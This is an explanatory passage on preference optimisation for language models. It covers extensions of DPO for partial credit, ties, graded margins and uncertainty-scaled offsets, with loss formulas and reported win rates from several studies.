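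Partial credit makes sense when the middle response is useful in itself. Somebody who reads "He ate nothing" understands the French sentence about eating almost nothing better than somebody who reads "He ate almost everything". Partial credit can also help when a model never produces a correct answer, because the only improvement its own samples can then teach comes from comparing near misses with absurd answers. The developer should remove those comparisons once correct answers appear. Gopalan and colleagues showed, in an example with three responses, that too many comparisons between the middle and worst responses can make the best one less likely.

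If the near miss is an error to remove, the correct answer should be the chosen response in every comparison. A grade can still set the offset or weight of each pair without training the model to prefer 398 to 41.

#### Ties

Two responses can also be equally good or equally bad, and ordinary DPO has no way to express this. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced Bradley–Terry with older statistical models that include a third outcome. In the version based on work by Rao and Kupper, a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to notice:

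P(y_w wins) = σ(margin − log 3)

P(tie) = 8 × σ(margin − log 3) × σ(−margin − log 3)

The numbers 3 and 8 come from assuming that evenly matched responses, with a margin of 0, tie half the time, so each wins with probability 0.25. At a margin of 2, the probability of a tie falls to 0.25. For pairs with a winner, the loss is the same as ODPO's with a fixed offset of log 3 ≈ 1.10. For tied pairs, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero.

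The researchers tested this on translation and summarisation. For Chinese to English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the chosen one, reduced quality. Adding them with the new loss kept quality level with DPO on clear pairs alone, and the model stayed closer to the reference model.

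Ordinary DPO on clear pairs also led to large, arbitrary margins between translations of similar quality, so the model strongly favoured one over the other. On new tied pairs at β = 0.1, the margins had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the version with ties.

For the multiplication, a developer could label 408 and "four hundred and eight" as tied. The tie sets a zero margin, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities as it was in the reference model rather than making them equal. When training makes 408 more likely, the same answer in words should therefore become more likely too. The developer could also label 398 and 41 as tied, to record that both are wrong. Most of the pairs in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment contained two acceptable refusals, so a tie would have suited them. A tied pair has no effect on the model at the start of training, so it could not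 have begun by making one of those refusals less likely.

### How reliable the grades are

People find it harder to say how much better a response is than to say which is better. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, point out that annotators who agree on the order of two responses may still give them inconsistent scores. Their alternative is to show a judge two preference pairs and ask which has the larger difference. The margin of the weaker pair then becomes the offset for the stronger one:

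loss = −log σ(margin of stronger pair − margin of weaker pair)

Training treats the second margin as a constant and limits it to a fixed range. Otherwise, a model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with several losses. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO, according to a reward model. For the first column, they derived the comparisons between pairs from the dataset's ratings. For the second, they used only 5,000 pairs and asked GPT-4.1-mini to compare them.

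| Use of the grades | Full dataset | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Offset equal to the gap in ratings | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weight equal to the gap in ratings | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Offset from comparing random pairs | 62.4% | 62.2% |

Offsets worked better than weights in both columns, and comparing pairs was clearly better than using ratings on the smaller dataset but not on the full one. The reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, so its scores may favour methods that use UltraFeedback's ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, which has a different judge, the length-corrected scores on the full dataset were 11.7 for DPO, 12.4 for offsets from ratings and 14.2 for offsets from comparisons.

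Even with accurate grades, the model's margins on unseen pairs did not closely match the true gaps in ratings. The correlation was 0.34 when the offset was the gap in ratings, compared with 0.29 for DPO.

A variant that trained on every pair equally often, including the weakest preferences, identified the preferred response in 80.0% of unseen pairs, versus 71.1% when Chittepu and colleagues compared random pairs. But it wrote worse responses, with a win rate of 57.8%. It was more accurate on weak preferences and less accurate on strong ones, and they suspect that it was fitting noise.

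In chat data, a small gap often means that judges could have gone either way, which is a good reason to give it less emphasis. In arithmetic, there is no such doubt about the small gap between 408 and 398. The method would still give it too little emphasis, because it uses the weaker pair in each comparison only to set the offset. If a judge rated 408 over 41 as a stronger preference than 408 over 398, comparing those two pairs would provide no training against 398.

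Noise also affects offsets and weights differently. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, as before, the best-fitting margin in ordinary DPO is 1.39. A weight does not change this margin, because it multiplies the loss on right and wrong labels alike. An offset of 1.39 raises the margin to 2.51, so the model moves much further on the same unreliable labels.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested offsets on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people recorded how strong each preference was. The table shows win rates against DPO on 800 prompts, with 95% confidence intervals.

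| Loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| Offset proportional to the strength label | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| The same, with a learned noise scale | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
| The same, also corrected for length | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

ODPO's advantage over DPO is too small to distinguish from chance with either model. Khorasani and colleagues argue that strength labels are more reliable for some prompts than for others, so they divide the difference between margin and offset by a scale q that depends on the prompt:

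loss = −log σ((margin − Δ) / q)

The scale q can range from 0.5 to 2. A multiplication problem might have a low q because judges agree about it, and a request for a poem might have a high q. For a pair with an offset of 1 and a margin of 0, the push is more than five times as strong at q = 0.5 as at q = 2.

To learn the scale, the researchers trained five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured how far the margins on the remaining prompts fell short of the offsets. A small network then learned to predict q from the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing a constant scale with the learned one raised the win rate from 56.6% to 65.3% with the correction for length, but by only about one point without it.

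These figures come from one training run per method, and the auxiliary models make the method require considerably more compute than DPO. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that a high q may reflect a difficult prompt or mistakes by the auxiliary models rather than disagreement among annotators. If the prompt is difficult but its labels are correct, as with a hard multiplication, a high q weakens training where the model most needs it.
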